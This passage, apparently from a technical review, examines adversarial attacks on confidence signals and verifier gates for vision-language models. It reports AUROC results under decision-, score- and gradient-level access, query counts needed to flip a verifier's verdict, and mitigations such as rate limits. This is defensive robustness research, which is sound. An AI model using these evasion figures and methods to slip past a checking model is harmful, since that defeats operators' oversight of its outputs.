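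Attacked pictures are different, because an attack can make a classifier very confident in a wrong label while leaving that label easy to change. Kalita and Singh tested 14 classifiers with ordinary attacks, which are meant to produce a wrong label rather than preserve the prediction. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked pictures from clean ones when the attacker did not know about the check.

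| Largest change per colour value, out of 255 | Consistency | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

They then gave the attacker a second goal of keeping the new prediction stable under the six changes, and repeated the test on four of the classifiers at the two larger budgets. With a heavy weight on stability, the AUROC of the consistency score fell to 0.09 and 0.05, so attacked pictures looked more stable than clean ones. But only 6% and 9% of those attacks changed the label, compared with 98% and 100% when the attacker ignored the check.

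Kalita and Singh conclude that the attacker can seldom both fool the classifier and escape detection. Their intermediate setting, which puts a lighter weight on stability, weakens this conclusion. At the largest budget, 86% of attacks in that setting still changed the label, and the detection AUROC was 0.67. So an attacker can keep most of the success rate while making detection much less reliable. Kalita and Singh tried only one adaptive objective and do not claim robustness.

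The consistency score did better at ranking right predictions above wrong ones on attacked pictures, which is the ranking a gate needs, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 at every setting. However, the attacker was not trying to reverse that ranking. An attacker who preserves the answer would not face the conflict between changing the label and keeping it stable, and could aim to make wrong predictions more stable and right ones less so. The study did not test such an attack.

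### Asking a second model

A verifier is a second model that checks confidence in place of the model that gave the answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave the verifier the image, the question and the answer, and had it judge whether the answer was correct. They used four models and tested all twelve pairings of an answering model with a different verifier. The attacker always had full access to the answering model and had to keep its answer the same.

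They then gave the attacker more access to the verifier. An attacker who sees only decisions can search for the point where the verifier switches from accepting to rejecting. An attacker who sees scores can use repeated queries to estimate which changes move the score most. This attacker had 600 queries per image. At the highest level of access, the attacker also sees the verifier's gradients.

| Access to the verifier | AUROC, all twelve pairs | AUROC, nine pairs with exact gradients |
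|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| None | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Decisions only | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Scores | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Gradients | 0.287 | 0.223 |

Images prepared against the answering model harmed the verifier much less than the answering model's own signal, which had an AUROC of about 0.05 on those images. Attacks that used only the verifier's scores reduced its performance to roughly chance, and attacks that used its gradients reversed its ranking in all nine pairs with exact gradients.

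The nine-pair column is the better guide to the gradient attack because, when Molmo was the verifier, the attacker calculated gradients using a slightly different version of Molmo's image processing from the one that produced the reported scores. In one of the three Molmo pairs, AUROC stayed at 0.744, almost the same as without an attack, because the search followed the wrong gradients.

The attacker with no access did more damage than the one who could see decisions, probably because of how the researchers scored the no-access case. For each item, they used whichever available image, original or attacked, hurt the verifier's ranking most. A real attacker without access couldn't make that choice, so 0.571 is probably too pessimistic. The two results are also too close to rank reliably.

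The verifiers' main weakness was poor performance even without an attack. Their AUROC averaged 0.655, well below the 0.72 to 0.83 typical of signals inside the answering models. In two pairs where Molmo judged POPE answers, it scored at or below chance on the original images.

### The answers an attacker cannot flip

An attacker who saw only decisions could reverse the verifier's verdict on about half of the items. The verdict held on the rest because the verifier's original score was too far from its decision threshold. In the pair with the strongest verifier, the average distance from the threshold was 0.335 for items whose verdict held and 0.047 for items whose verdict flipped.

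An operator can measure these distances before any attack and so predict which verdicts are fragile. The distances don't show which verdicts are right, because a verifier that is very confident in a wrong answer will also keep its verdict under attack.

The average AUROC of 0.601 also understates the danger from an attacker who can see only the gate's decisions. Moving a score from just below the threshold to just above it may hardly change the ranking, but it makes the gate accept an answer it would have rejected. That small change is enough for someone who wants one particular wrong answer accepted, and it was possible for about half of the items.

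### A better reader in the second model

Probing a verifier's hidden states can give more accurate results than asking for its verdict. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) does this for text. An observer model reads source passages, a question and another model's response, without writing anything. A linear probe then uses the observer's average hidden state over the response, taken at a middle layer, to predict whether any part of the response lacks support in the passages.

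The probe was trained on about 15,000 labelled responses and had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 with four observers. Asking the same observers directly gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728. One trained probe works on responses from several models, including commercial ones whose internals are not accessible. But the observer has to run at the same numerical precision as in training, because accidental mismatches lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

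This addresses the verifier's poor accuracy on ordinary inputs, at least for checking text against sources. The results come from ordinary responses, so they don't show how well the approach resists attack. The vision-language experiments are a reason for caution, because most of the probes, which were small neural networks, were easy to manipulate once the attacker had gradients. An attacker who also knew the observer's weights could use the same method, although text is harder to alter in small steps than an image.

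### Running a gate

An operator whose users can submit images to a model with public weights is safest assuming that an attacker can manipulate any confidence signal taken from a single run of that model. A verifier helps if its weights are private and its scores stay hidden. Its decisions are hard to hide completely, because users can see which answers the gate accepts.

Limiting repeated submissions of nearly identical images should make this access less useful. The attack needed a median of 132 queries to get the first flipped decision from the strongest verifier, and medians of 52 to 63 for weaker ones. A limit of 50 queries per image would have stopped at least half of these successful attacks, unless the attacker spread the queries over several accounts.

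An operator could require both the internal signal and the verifier to accept an answer. An attacker who can reach only the answering model would then still have to get past the verifier, which has an AUROC of about 0.57. This protection is weak, though better than a reversed signal, and the requirement would also reject correct answers whose internal score the attacker had lowered. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not test this combination.

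Any defence needs an adaptive test on the complete gate, at the threshold the operator will actually use.

Several defences still lack such a test, including retraining the whole model, image filters against an attacker who knows about them, and combinations of signals. The most important gap is the lack of tests on signals that compare repeated answers, such as semantic entropy. To raise a wrong answer's confidence on these measures, an attacker would have to make the model sample that answer more consistently, not just keep it the most probable one.

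Manipulating agreement among sampled answers may be harder than moving a probe's score, but randomness alone doesn't prevent it. The attack on smoothing succeeded by averaging over random draws, and an attacker might do something similar with sampled answers. Protecting agreement would also be of little use where it is barely informative, as with Gemma's GQA answers. On original images, agreement among 40 samples had an AUROC of only 0.552, compared with 0.808 for the SAPLMA probe.
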